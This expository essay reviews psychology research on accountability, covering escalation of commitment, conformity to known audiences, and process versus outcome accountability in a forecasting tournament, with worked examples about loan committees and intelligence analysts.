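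Responsibility for a failing choice may well make people reluctant to abandon it, but studies do not always find this effect. In 1976, Staw reported that people invested more in a failing course when they were personally responsible for choosing it. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate this with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result.

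Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people more responsive to evidence that a project was failing. The three that worked best were making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, setting a minimum target in advance that would lead to a change of policy if missed, and evaluating people on how they made the decision instead of on how it turned out. Holding people accountable for the outcome tended to increase escalation of commitment.

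The finding about accountability has not held up well. FORRT's public record of replication attempts lists one for *Deescalation Strategies*, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as a failure. The team followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger demand for accountability, and again neither kind of accountability had an effect.

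*Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, describes a smaller experiment with more encouraging results. Students played a manager mentoring a trainee whose reports were mostly bad. At each of eight stages, they could read messages about the trainee and then had to keep, transfer or dismiss him. Some learned that a committee had picked the trainee. Others learned that they had picked him themselves, and some of this second group also learned at the start that experts would ask them to explain how they had made their decisions.

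Students who had picked the trainee and did not have to explain themselves kept him longest. Those who expected to explain themselves were much less likely to favour good news when choosing which messages to open, mainly in the early stages. Moser and colleagues conclude that accountability for the decision process reduces escalation, more so at later stages. They analysed only 76 students in three groups. The tests that supported their conclusion about keeping the trainee either combined the accountable students with those who had not picked him or assumed a ranking of all three groups, so they provide only weak evidence about accountability itself.

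In another set of experiments, Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for a failing decision did not look for more favourable information than others did. But they interpreted what they found more favourably, which partly explained why they reinvested. A reviewer who asks only whether someone consulted the right documents could miss this bias. It would be more useful to ask how the person interpreted the worst news in them.

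### Delaying the commitment

The evidence supports telling people, before they see the file, that they will have to explain their judgment, and keeping them from taking a position until they have worked through the file. The second is harder because many ordinary procedures unintentionally lead people to take a position early, which gives them something to defend. For example, the first field on a form may be for a recommendation, a manager may ask for a "first impression" in the corridor, or a meeting may open with each person saying which way they lean.

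A loan committee could move the decision to the last page of its form. On the earlier pages, officers would write what the evidence shows, what counts against approving the loan and what counts against refusing it. The committee should also check that officers complete the pages in that order, because the earlier pages don't serve their purpose if officers fill them in after making up their minds. On a computer, the decision page could stay locked until the officer has finished the others.

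People often need to try out an opinion before they can test it, and a ban on provisional views would be hard to enforce. As a compromise, an officer might keep private notes, including a tentative answer, that the committee will never see. The 1989 experiment suggests this could work, because giving an anonymous rating did not make unaccountable participants' thinking simpler. But nobody in that experiment gave a private rating while expecting to justify a public one later, so the compromise is a reasonable guess that needs a trial.

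Asking for a justification earlier will not remove people's long-standing views on a subject. The Danish experiment suggests hiding the labels that trigger those views. A council could ask its members to work out which of two suppliers performed better before telling them which one is private. Members might still explain the result away, but they would already have recorded what the figures show. In this case, an early commitment could help because members would have committed to a reading of the evidence before they knew which side it favoured.

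### When review can only come afterwards

Sometimes nobody can ask for reasons until a decision has been made. A doctor in an emergency has to treat the patient first, and a bank may discover a problem only when a borrower stops paying. By then it is too late to improve the original decision, but the review can concentrate on the decision that usually follows, such as whether to continue the treatment or lend more money.

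One option is to give the next decision to someone else. Government Executive's *How to Escape From Your Bad Decisions* (2013) describes a study of California banks in which managers who had come to believe that defaulted clients would recover gave them second loans. When senior managers left, their replacements were more willing to write the loans off. The replacements had no earlier approval of their own to defend, although new managers may also differ from old ones in other ways. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation and found conditional support for it.

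The new decision-maker needs some distance from the first. The three studies in *Vicarious entrapment* (2009) found that people who took the first decision-maker's perspective, or whose interests were tied to that person's, also put more into the failing investment. A close deputy is therefore a poor choice of reviewer, and asking a reviewer to start by taking the first person's perspective could backfire. The evidence for changing who is responsible is mixed, which is how FORRT classifies a 2022 test of the idea by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt.

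Another option is to decide in advance what would count as failure, as in Simonson and Staw's minimum targets. When a loan officer approves a loan, they could record that two missed payments will rule out further lending. The officer is then committed to a stopping rule as well as to the loan, and can follow the rule without looking inconsistent. The rule has to be set when the loan is approved, so it belongs on the approval form even when nobody expects a review.

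An organisation can also reduce the penalty for admitting a mistake. If officers keep their bonus when they report a bad loan early and lose it when they hide one, they have less reason to defend the loan. This is different from making the project itself less likely to fail, which Barton and colleagues found did not reduce escalation.

If the same person has to make the next decision and no one set a target, the reviewer can still avoid asking "Why did you approve this loan?", which invites the officer to defend the approval. The reviewer can instead ask, "Knowing what we know today, would you lend to this borrower for the first time?" This calls for a new judgment, and the officer can answer "no" without first conceding that the original approval was wrong. None of the experiments described here tested that wording, so a reviewer who uses it should also put the question to someone with no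 stake in the loan and compare the two answers.

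## Choosing the audience and what is known of its views

People who have not yet taken a position may still know which one their audience prefers. Suppose an intelligence analyst has to judge whether a foreign government is secretly building nuclear weapons, and the minister who will read the assessment has said in public that it is. The analyst has no earlier view to defend and plenty of time to read the evidence, but agreeing with the minister is easiest to justify. Tetlock and Mellers warn that an agency that tells analysts to satisfy their political customers may quietly encourage such agreement.

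### Tetlock's 1983 experiment on known and unknown audiences

In another 1983 study, Tetlock compared audiences whose views participants knew with one whose views they did not. *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* (Kunka, 1985) describes the design. Participants answered a short questionnaire about three current social issues. One group was unaccountable, and the other three expected to justify their answers face to face to a liberal partner, a conservative partner or a partner whose views they did not know. The design resembled the half of the 1989 experiment in which people wrote down their thoughts first.

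As in the 1989 study, the partner would see the answers but not the notes, so Tetlock could compare what people said publicly with what they wrote privately.

People expecting a liberal partner gave more liberal answers than people who expected no discussion, and people expecting a conservative partner gave more conservative ones. Neither group's notes were more complex than those of the no-discussion group. Only people who knew nothing about their partner's views wrote more complex notes. Their answers were slightly more liberal than the no-discussion group's, but the difference could have been due to chance.

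The 1989 experiment found the same pattern among participants who wrote first, but a later test did not. In *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected to explain those views to a person whose opinions they did not know, and the rest were promised anonymity. The accountable students' answers were not reliably more complex (p = 0.324).

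Accountable students were also more likely to drop out of Ploger's experiment, so the students who finished in the two groups may not have been comparable. This undergraduate thesis is not enough to overturn the earlier results, but the dropouts suggest that some people would rather say nothing than think harder when faced with a stranger who might disagree. Employees usually can't withdraw, but they may be able to avoid contentious cases.

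### Pretending, being persuaded and playing safe

An analyst whose assessment moves towards the minister's view may be pretending to agree, may have come to agree, or may have chosen a middling answer because it is safe. The assessment could look the same in each case, but the agency would need to respond differently. If the analyst is pretending, a colleague could learn their honest view by asking in private, which wouldn't help if the analyst has come to agree. If the analyst chose a middling answer for safety, the agency can infer little from it about what they believe.

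In the interview with Beck, Tetlock called pretending an "elastic-band" shift, because it reverses once the audience has gone. Researchers can test for this by cancelling the audience. Kunka reviews experiments in which people expected to hear from someone with a known position and then learned they would not. They either did not shift or soon went back to their original opinion. People also seem to shift only when they believe somebody will monitor their opinions. In the 1983 experiment, public answers shifted considerably more than private notes did, which suggests that much of the agreement was pretended.

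If people have sincerely considered the audience's side, their private notes should change along with their public answers. Tetlock and colleagues found this in 1989, when ratings shifted only among people who had first had time to write down their thoughts. They also checked whether socially anxious people shifted more, as one might expect if the motive was to avoid disapproval, and found almost no relationship (correlations were below 0.10). However, they considered their design a weak test of personality differences.

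Older research complicates this account. According to Kunka, people tend to move towards the other side when they have had no chance to prepare and the issue matters little to them. If they have had time to prepare or care about the issue, they are more likely to harden their position. One possible explanation is that people prepare in different ways. Someone who spends five minutes rehearsing their own arguments may become more stubborn, while someone who imagines the partner's arguments may come to accept some of them. None of these experiments controlled how people used the time.

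People can play safe by giving a moderate answer, which is easy to defend, makes them look open-minded and leaves them room to move later. Early experiments could not distinguish this caution from conformity because the audience always disagreed with the participant, so a step towards the audience was also a step towards the middle. Kunka describes how Cialdini and colleagues in 1973 and Hass in 1975 separated the two. When participants did not know the audience's position, and so had no known view to conform to, they moved towards the centre of the scale. When the audience held a more extreme version of their own view, they moved slightly towards the centre, although conformity should have made them more extreme. This movement was smaller than caution alone would predict, so both teams concluded that participants felt both pressures at once.

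This raises a doubt about Tetlock's results, because people with an unknown audience may just choose the midpoint to avoid thinking. The private notes are the best evidence against this, since choosing the midpoint does not require any extra arguments. In the 1989 experiment, people who wrote first for an unknown audience had more complex notes than unaccountable people. Their notes were also more balanced, with thoughts on the more common side making up an average of 75 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for unaccountable people.

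The average ratings are less helpful. They barely changed for an unknown audience, but that could also happen if liberals and conservatives had both moved slightly towards the middle. Kunka points out that Tetlock's 1983 data do not show where each participant started, and proposes measuring people's political views first. Moderates facing a partisan audience would then be especially informative, because they would move towards the audience if they were conforming, away from it if they were hardening their views, and not at all if they were playing safe.

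It can also be hard to distinguish pretending to agree with an audience from sincerely agreeing. Hass suggested thinking of an attitude as a range of opinions that a person finds acceptable, not as a single point. An analyst who thinks the chance of a weapons programme is between 30 and 60 per cent could tell a worried minister 60 and a sceptical one 30 without feeling dishonest. Hass found that people are less aware of shifting within their range than of misrepresenting their beliefs. Asking analysts whether they felt pressure is therefore a poor way to find out whether the audience influenced them.

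### When the audience is a department

People can also adapt to the way their audience likes to make decisions, even if they do not know which answer it prefers. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertisements with staff from the account, research and creative departments of several agencies. Participants first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The researchers varied how informative the data were and whether participants expected to answer for their predictions. They then estimated how much weight each person gave to the data and to their own opinion.

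Accountable staff from the account and research departments gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, and accountable creative staff gave it less weight than unaccountable creative staff did. The researchers' explanation is that people moved towards the style of the colleagues they felt they answered to, since supervisors in account and research departments favour quantitative analysis, while creative departments favour empathy and personal judgment. If so, people did not need to know a supervisor's opinion of any particular advertisement, and concealing it would probably have made little difference.

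One clear benefit of accountability was that participants paid close attention to the data and relied more on their own judgment when the data were uninformative. But it also made them more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate, so a manager who takes confidence as a sign of careful thought could easily be misled. The researchers warn that a group drawn from several departments may find it harder to agree.

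### When accountable people resist

Knowing what the audience thinks does not always lead to conformity. In one experiment, researchers prompted participants to focus either on getting along with others or on being accurate, then gave them a business decision to make. Each participant learned that another member of their group favoured a poor solution. Only some participants expected to explain their own decision to that person.

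Participants who were focused on accuracy and expected to explain themselves made better decisions and did not simply follow their colleague. The other three groups, which lacked one or both of these conditions, conformed. Perhaps people who want to be right and know they will have to face someone who disagrees have to work out exactly why they disagree.

Tetlock and colleagues found some support for this idea in 1989. Among participants who expected a liberal partner, those with more conservative opinions tended to write more complex notes (a correlation of 0.24). Among those who expected a conservative partner, liberals did not write more complex notes than conservatives. The researchers attribute the difference to the mostly liberal views of the participants, which meant that conservatives who disagreed with a liberal partner also disagreed with most fellow students. People who disagree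 with their audience may therefore think harder when most others share the audience's view.

### Whether staff can really be kept guessing

Researchers can tell participants that they will meet a stranger, but most employees answer to someone they know. An analyst can read the minister's speeches, and a loan officer can see which applications the committee has approved. People with a lot at stake may work hard to find out what their audience wants. Tetlock mentioned to Beck how much time political leaders spend with pollsters.

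People may also guess an audience's views when they have been told nothing about them. Tetlock thought that participants in his 1983 study who did not know their partner's views gave slightly more liberal answers because they expected another student to be liberal. Kunka suggests instead that they may have already considered themselves moderate and seen no need to shift. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

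An organisation can check how much its staff know about a reviewer's views by asking them to predict, anonymously, the reviewer's decisions on 50 cases and comparing their predictions with the actual decisions. If the reviewer approves 40 of the 50, someone who predicts approval every time will be right in 80 per cent of cases. That person may know nothing about how the reviewer judges individual cases, but they know which way the reviewer leans, which is enough to let them conform. If staff can predict the reviewer's decisions, telling the reviewer not to discuss new cases will do little to hide the reviewer's views.

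### Which remedies researchers have tested

Concealing the audience's views is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Tetlock found benefits in 1983 and 1989, but Ploger did not. All three experiments asked for opinions on controversial issues and measured the complexity of what people wrote, so they do not show that concealment makes decisions more accurate. Concealment may also have a drawback, since Simonson's experiments with decoys suggest that people who do not know their critics' tastes may choose whatever is easiest to defend to anyone.

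A mixed panel, whose members openly disagree, is another option. No single answer will please everyone on it, so people may have to weigh the arguments on each side. *Coping with Accountability Cross-Pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) distinguishes two responses to conflicting audiences. Some people work to find a complex compromise, while others use low-effort tactics to evade the conflict. Tetlock also told Beck that answering to too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis". A mixed panel should probably set a deadline and insist on a recommendation. The advertising experiment suggests that members should also come from different professions, because people who disagree about a case may still share a preference for one kind of argument.

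The political scientist Alexander George proposed a more structured version, called multiple advocacy. Advocates from different parts of an organisation debate the options while the leaders conceal their own views. According to Psych Safety, Tetlock singled this out in 1985 as a promising subject for research, but he did not report that it worked.

Rotating reviewers may help, but this is inferred from the same findings and has not been tested. People who do not know which reviewer will read their justification cannot tailor it to that person, but they can tailor it to the typical reviewer. If four out of five reviewers are lenient, a loan officer who always writes for a lenient reader will be right 80 per cent of the time. Rotation is likely to help only if the reviewers really differ and staff cannot find out in advance whose turn it is.

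An audience could also make it known that it cares most about accuracy. The business-decision experiment is encouraging, but the researchers changed the participants' own goals, not their beliefs about what the audience wanted, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer could produce the same effect by announcing an interest in accuracy. Staff are more likely to believe such an announcement if they have seen a colleague promoted after correctly contradicting the reviewer.

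### Intelligence analysts and their political customers

A minister's views on foreign policy are usually public, so an intelligence agency cannot rely on hiding them from its analysts. It could instead try to make analysts less dependent on the minister's approval. Tetlock and Mellers compare two extremes, one in which analysts serve the political priorities of elected leaders and one in which they are as independent as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In favour of independence, they cite evidence that more independent central banks better manage the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. But they warn that analysts who answer only to each other might start writing only for each other and neglect what policy makers urgently need to know.

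They do not say what the right balance is. The comparison with central banks is also limited, because a central bank can set interest rates without asking a politician to act, while an intelligence assessment achieves little if no policy maker reads it.

Analysts need to know some of their customers' views, particularly how harmful they consider each kind of mistake. Tetlock and Mellers explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell two things apart and the amount of evidence that person requires before raising an alarm. The evidence does not always show whether a country is building nuclear weapons. If two analysts are equally skilled, the one who warns on weak evidence will wrongly suspect more innocent countries, while the one who waits for strong evidence will miss more weapons programs.

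For example, suppose a minister thinks that missing a weapons programme would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability that the programme exists and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, then staying silent has an expected harm of 20p and issuing a warning has an expected harm of 1 − p. A warning is better when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. For a minister who considers both mistakes equally bad, p would have to be above 50 per cent.

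An analyst who puts the probability at 10 per cent should therefore warn the first minister but not the second, because their needs differ. But if the analyst raises the estimate from 10 to 40 per cent because the first minister seems to want a warning, the analyst is conforming. Tetlock and Mellers note that accountability that changes only the threshold for a warning does not make analysts better at telling weapons programmes from innocent activity. If analysts think the threshold shifts with political fashion, they may even stop thinking carefully, since conforming is an easier way to get ahead.

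The agency could therefore ask the minister for the question, the deadline and how bad a needless warning would be compared with a failure to warn, but not for a preferred answer. The analyst would give a probability and the best evidence against it to a panel of colleagues from different fields, who would keep their own views private until then. Someone else could then apply the minister's threshold to decide whether to issue a warning. This would also make it harder to inflate a probability to support a policy, a practice some forecasters defend as making "the right mistake".

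This arrangement is an inference from the experiments, and the analyst would still know what the minister has said in public. To test whether that knowledge matters, the agency could give two groups of analysts the same file and tell only one group who asked for the assessment. It should repeat the comparison with requests from ministers who expect to find a weapons programme and from ministers who doubt there is one. If the informed group gives higher estimates than the other group for the first kind of minister and lower estimates for the second, the analysts are probably adjusting their estimates to suit the minister.

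## Judging the reasoning or judging the result

Under process accountability, the audience judges how someone reached a decision, while under outcome accountability it judges how the decision turned out. For example, a panel reviewing an analyst's estimate of whether a country has a weapons programme can ask how the analyst arrived at it, or wait to see whether the programme exists. Hybrid accountability combines both kinds, such as by giving people a score for each.

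### Luck, gaming and empty procedure

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes how managers and researchers have argued, sometimes bitterly, over whether to judge people by their reasoning or their results in schools, health care, auditing and intelligence work. Supporters of process accountability, which judges the reasoning, think people should answer for what they can control. They believe that judging results mostly rewards good luck and punishes bad luck.

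Luck matters most when there are few results to judge. Suppose a careful loan officer's loans each have a 5 per cent chance of default, and a careless officer's loans each have a 10 per cent chance. If each officer makes 20 loans, and one default does not make another more likely, the careful officer will have fewer defaults only about 61 per cent of the time. Otherwise the two will tie or the careless officer will have fewer. With 200 loans each, the careful officer will have fewer defaults about 96 per cent of the time.

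Some researchers also think that process accountability is less stressful, because people know that sound reasoning will protect them if the result is bad. This explanation has little support so far. Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and it found similar levels under process and outcome accountability.

One argument for outcome accountability is that it judges people on what the organisation wants, which for a lender is good loans rather than good paperwork. People tend to put their effort into whatever their audience examines, so examining something other than the goal can misdirect them. Results are also often easier to check than reasoning. Patil and colleagues add that process accountability can become a ritual, in which staff follow the approved steps and use them as a defence when things go badly. People judged on results have more reason to look for a better method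 when the approved one is poor.

People can game either system. A loan officer judged on defaults can approve only the safest applicants, and one judged on the quality of the file can paste in a well-worded paragraph from last month. Sluga warns that a poor measure of results may distort behaviour as much as a poor measure of process.

### The early advantage for process accountability

Most laboratory comparisons have favoured process accountability. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) reports three experiments in which people judged other people's attitudes. Participants who had to explain their process made more use of the information they had. Those held accountable only for accuracy gave estimates that varied more but tracked the true values no better.

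According to Sluga, process-accountable participants did not look up more information than outcome-accountable ones, so the difference was probably in how they used it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process-accountable participants also took in more irrelevant information, which fits Tetlock and Boettger's results on the dilution effect.

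Process accountability improved only parts of people's performance. In the first experiment it improved calibration, so events people called 70 per cent likely, for example, happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. In the second it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. But Hoffmann and colleagues report that it did not make judgments more accurate overall than no accountability did. Process accountability may therefore have looked good partly because outcome accountability did harm.

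### Tasks that people can and cannot explain

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task (*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, 2011). Participants played a marketing manager predicting how popular various phones for elderly people would be. The phones differed in features such as colour and shape, and participants learned from feedback after each prediction. Some expected a reviewer to judge only how well they could justify a prediction, and others expected the reviewer to judge only their accuracy.

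The researchers used two kinds of task. In an elemental task, each feature adds a fixed amount to the answer, whatever the other features are. In a configural task, the features combine less regularly, so a feature can matter a lot in one case and hardly at all in another.

Hoffmann and colleagues later used tasks of both kinds, which show the difference clearly. Their participants judged how poisonous imaginary bugs were from the length of the legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5, written here as x₁ to x₄. The two formulas were:

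- Elemental: toxicity = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄
- Configural: toxicity = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

In the elemental task, raising x₁ by one step always adds 4. In the configural task, the same step adds about 0.5 if x₂ and x₃ are both 0, and about 6.4 if they are both 5.

People can solve the elemental task by working out how much each feature counts and adding up the amounts, a method that is easy to explain. In the configural task they usually do better by remembering similar bugs and guessing a similar value. A loan officer does something like this when judging an application by its resemblance to one that went wrong, even though no single figure in it looks bad.

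In the elemental task of the phone experiments, process-accountable participants predicted more accurately than outcome-accountable ones. Hoffmann and colleagues and Sluga both report that the two groups did about equally well in the configural task, where judgments depend on resemblance to past cases. Patil and colleagues describe the same research as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks, so that claim needs caution. On either account, the benefit of process accountability did not extend to configural judgments.

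### Attempts to find the advantage again

Sluga repeated the elemental phone task with students from the same university's participant pool. Students accountable for their process again did better on average, but the difference was about half as large as before and could have been due to chance. Their confidence was no better calibrated, although it had been in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's research.

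Sluga also tried a version in which two of the four features had no bearing on popularity. She found no sign that process accountability backfired there, although the dilution effect might suggest that it would. Unlike Tetlock and Boettger's students, who had to predict Robert's grades, Sluga's students received feedback after almost every prediction, so they could learn which features were useless.

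Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no demand for justification, and found no benefit in either kind of task. In the configural experiment, 144 people judged 250 bugs and learned the right answer after each one. One group had to justify 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. A second group broke down the same number of judgments by how much each feature contributed, and a third did neither. In a final test on new bugs, the typical error on the 50-point scale was 6.2 for the group that justified its judgments, 5.7 for the group that broke them down and 5.5 for the third group.

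In the elemental experiment, with 110 people, the typical error was 6.2 when people had to justify their judgments and 5.8 when they didn't. Those results were about 11 times as likely if justification made no difference as if it improved accuracy. Having to justify a judgment made people slightly less confident in it but did not change how they went about the task.

Everyone in these experiments earned money for accuracy, so the comparison was closer to hybrid versus outcome accountability than to process accountability versus none. The demand for reasons was also mild, since participants wrote to an unseen reader and never faced an interview. A stronger demand might have had more effect.

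People who gave fuller justifications were not reliably more accurate, with correlations of −0.03 in the configural task and 0.16 in the elemental one. Many mentioned only superficial features of the bugs. A reviewer who graded people on their explanations would therefore have learned very little about who was best at the task.

### When a focus on process narrows attention

Process accountability can make people examine their reasoning but overlook how information is presented. *Taking the Blinders Off*, a conference paper on managers' decisions, describes a forecasting and investment task in which process-accountable participants focused too narrowly and became more susceptible to how the information was presented. Reminding them of the task's broader purpose reduced the problem, and the paper links the improvement to more comprehensive, longer-term forecasting. Patil and colleagues also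 cite an experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) in which process accountability made people more susceptible to decoys.

*How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports contrary evidence from an eye-tracking experiment, in which a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes. The conflicting findings may be compatible, because someone can study every number in a table without asking why it leaves out the later years. A loan committee could ask officers both how they read the figures and what the loan is supposed to achieve.

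### Why the laboratory may flatter process accountability

Patil and colleagues question whether the laboratory results apply to ordinary organisations. In most experiments, participants who must justify their process do not know what their audience considers a good one. But employees usually have a manual, and they can follow its steps without thinking, just as they can conform to their audience's known opinion.

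Experimenters may also have shown the two groups different degrees of respect. Process-accountable participants typically expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that someone is interested in it. Many outcome-accountable participants expected only a bonus for getting the answer right. Small changes in wording, such as from "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain", might matter too. Researchers do not yet know how much of the process advantage comes from such signals of respect.

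Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, which gave participants little time to learn from results. A much longer experiment led to a different conclusion.

### Ten months of forecasting

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability in a forecasting tournament. The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons, and could change their forecasts until each question closed. About two-thirds worked in teams and the rest worked alone.

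Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it gives people a goal without telling them how to reach it. But Chang and colleagues thought outcome accountability would do better over time, as people tried different methods and saw which ones worked.

#### How the process score worked

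All 1,850 participants first took a 90-minute course that taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened and to review their past mistakes. Process-accountable participants then received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked.

Half of the score came from four things a computer could count: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included in their reasons, how many news stories they opened on the site, and how many comments they marked as especially useful. The researchers chose these because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasons from 1 to 5 on how useful they were and how well they applied the course. About 11 people rated each explanation, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

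The researchers explained the general method to participants but kept the exact variables and formulas secret, which made the score harder to game. Some people still submitted comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu. The researchers excluded these comments, about 60 per cent of which came from a single forecaster.

#### How the Brier score works

Outcome-accountable participants received a Brier score for accuracy whenever a question closed. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each option and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the option occurred and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives option A a 75 per cent chance and option B 25 per cent, and A happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If B had happened, it would have been 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent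 for each option scores 0.5.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for saying what they believe. If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The second term comes from chance, and the forecaster cannot reduce it. The first term is smallest when q equals p. If p is 0.75, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.375, while one who says 0.95 to sound decisive can expect 0.455.

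The formula also gives the penalty for noise. A forecaster who randomly says 0.55 half the time and 0.95 the other half also has an expected score of 0.455, even though these forecasts are right on average. But if one person says 0.55 and another says 0.95, averaging their forecasts gives 0.75 and removes the extra penalty.

Forecasters could still have improved their raw scores by choosing easy questions. Chang and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty when they compared individuals.

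#### Accuracy and shared knowledge

The main comparison used each group's average forecast. The table gives the Brier scores of those averages and how often people changed their own forecasts after reading a group's explanations.

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

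On questions with two options, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 63 per cent chance would score about 0.28, and one who always gave it 59 per cent would score about 0.33. The gap between outcome and process accountability was therefore modest, but it was too consistent to be explained by chance, and it grew during the tournament.

For individual forecasters the difference was smaller. Process-accountable people had slightly worse Brier scores than outcome-accountable people (by an estimated 0.018), but the two groups did not differ detectably on a second measure of accuracy. They did about equally well on early questions, where process accountability was expected to have an advantage, and the outcome group did better on later ones. The hybrid group matched the outcome group throughout.

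Averaging may have favoured outcome accountability. If outcome accountability makes individuals' judgments noisier, as Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found, averaging hundreds of forecasts cancels out most of the added noise. This can help an agency that pools many forecasts, but not a bank that relies on one officer's judgment of each loan.

The groups also received different feedback. People in the process group could see how each question had turned out but received their detailed accuracy scores only after the tournament. The outcome group may have improved because it answered for results, because it saw its scores sooner, or both. An organisation could give everyone accuracy scores without making anybody answer for them, but this experiment did not test that.

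Process accountability had a clear advantage in sharing knowledge because its writers persuaded more readers to change their forecasts. About 85 per cent of changed forecasts became more accurate, whichever group had written the explanation. For every 1,000 readings, writers under process accountability therefore prompted about 90 helpful changes, compared with about 84 under hybrid and 70 under outcome accountability. The readers they persuaded did not improve their forecasts by more than readers persuaded by the other groups.

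In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to follow the guidelines, had the least accurate average forecast. Perhaps good forecasters follow guidelines partly because they are careful, and rewarding other people for following them does not make those people as careful. For example, people can easily add links to an explanation without thinking any harder.

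#### The comparison with no accountability

Chang and colleagues also report a score of 0.41 for people who were not accountable at all. This appears to be the largest effect in the study, but they describe inconsistently how people entered this group. In the abstract, they include the unaccountable group among the randomly assigned forecasters. In the account of recruitment, they describe a separate set of volunteers who joined after reading media coverage and were then randomly assigned to outcome accountability or none. According to the results section, assignment to the unaccountable group was not random.

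If the volunteers were randomly split, the fairest comparison is with the outcome-accountable people recruited in the same way, who scored 0.28. If the split wasn't random, some of the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group. The unaccountable group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, because outcome-accountable people without training scored 0.27 elsewhere in the tournament, but the lack of feedback could explain much more.

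### Choosing what to judge

Process accountability suits stable work, such as checking an applicant's identity, where the steps are known to produce good results. Someone has to confirm that the steps work, since process accountability can lock a bad procedure in place. Chang and colleagues also point out that the more precisely an organisation can define the steps, the easier it becomes to hand the job to an algorithm.

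When conditions keep changing, people need freedom to depart from standard procedures, and outcome accountability gives them a reason to find out what works. But outcome accountability requires clear results that arrive soon enough to learn from. The tournament produced such results several times a month. If a bank's loans take five years to fail, the results come too late to learn from, and the bank's officers may have moved on before anyone can judge them.

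People can be held accountable for outcomes even when chance plays a large part, as it does in forecasting, but judging them fairly then requires more results. A loan officer's default rate means little if it is based on only 20 loans. Sometimes nobody can establish the right judgment, even in hindsight. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a study of professional regulators, notes that researchers then judge the process instead, using standards such as consistency and the absence of bias.

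If colleagues need to learn from each other's reasoning, the evidence favours hybrid accountability over judging outcomes alone. In the tournament, hybrid accountability kept most of the accuracy of outcome accountability and most of the persuasiveness of process accountability. The researchers tested only an equal weighting of the two scores. People may concentrate on whichever score is easier to raise, so an organisation should check whether both improve.

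A loan committee could ask officers to state the probability that each borrower will default, use Brier scores to measure the accuracy of those forecasts once the loans end, and ask colleagues to rate how useful the officers' written reasons are. The Brier scores would cover only approved loans, because the bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An officer who refuses too many good applicants could therefore have an excellent score, so the committee would still need to review the reasoning behind a sample of refusals.

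## Decisions in which the decider has something to gain

The forecasters in the tournament had nothing to gain from being wrong, but a loan officer whose cousin applies for a loan might, and so might an official who can exempt a friend from a rule. In most of the classic accountability experiments, participants had no stake in the answer. The results therefore show when accountability makes people think harder, but provide little evidence about whether it makes them give up an answer that suits them, since someone who wants a particular answer can use the extra thought to defend it.

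### Grading one's own work

The students in Sedikides and colleagues' experiments had only their good opinion of themselves at stake. In the first of the four experiments, 77 students graded their own short essays on five points, such as clarity and logic. Before grading, about half learned that they would spend ten minutes defending their grades to Chris Becker, a doctoral student who had won prizes for writing. On a scale from 1 (an F) to 9 (an A), these students gave themselves 6.31 on average, while students who expected to stay anonymous gave themselves 6.82. The difference is about half the step from B to B minus.

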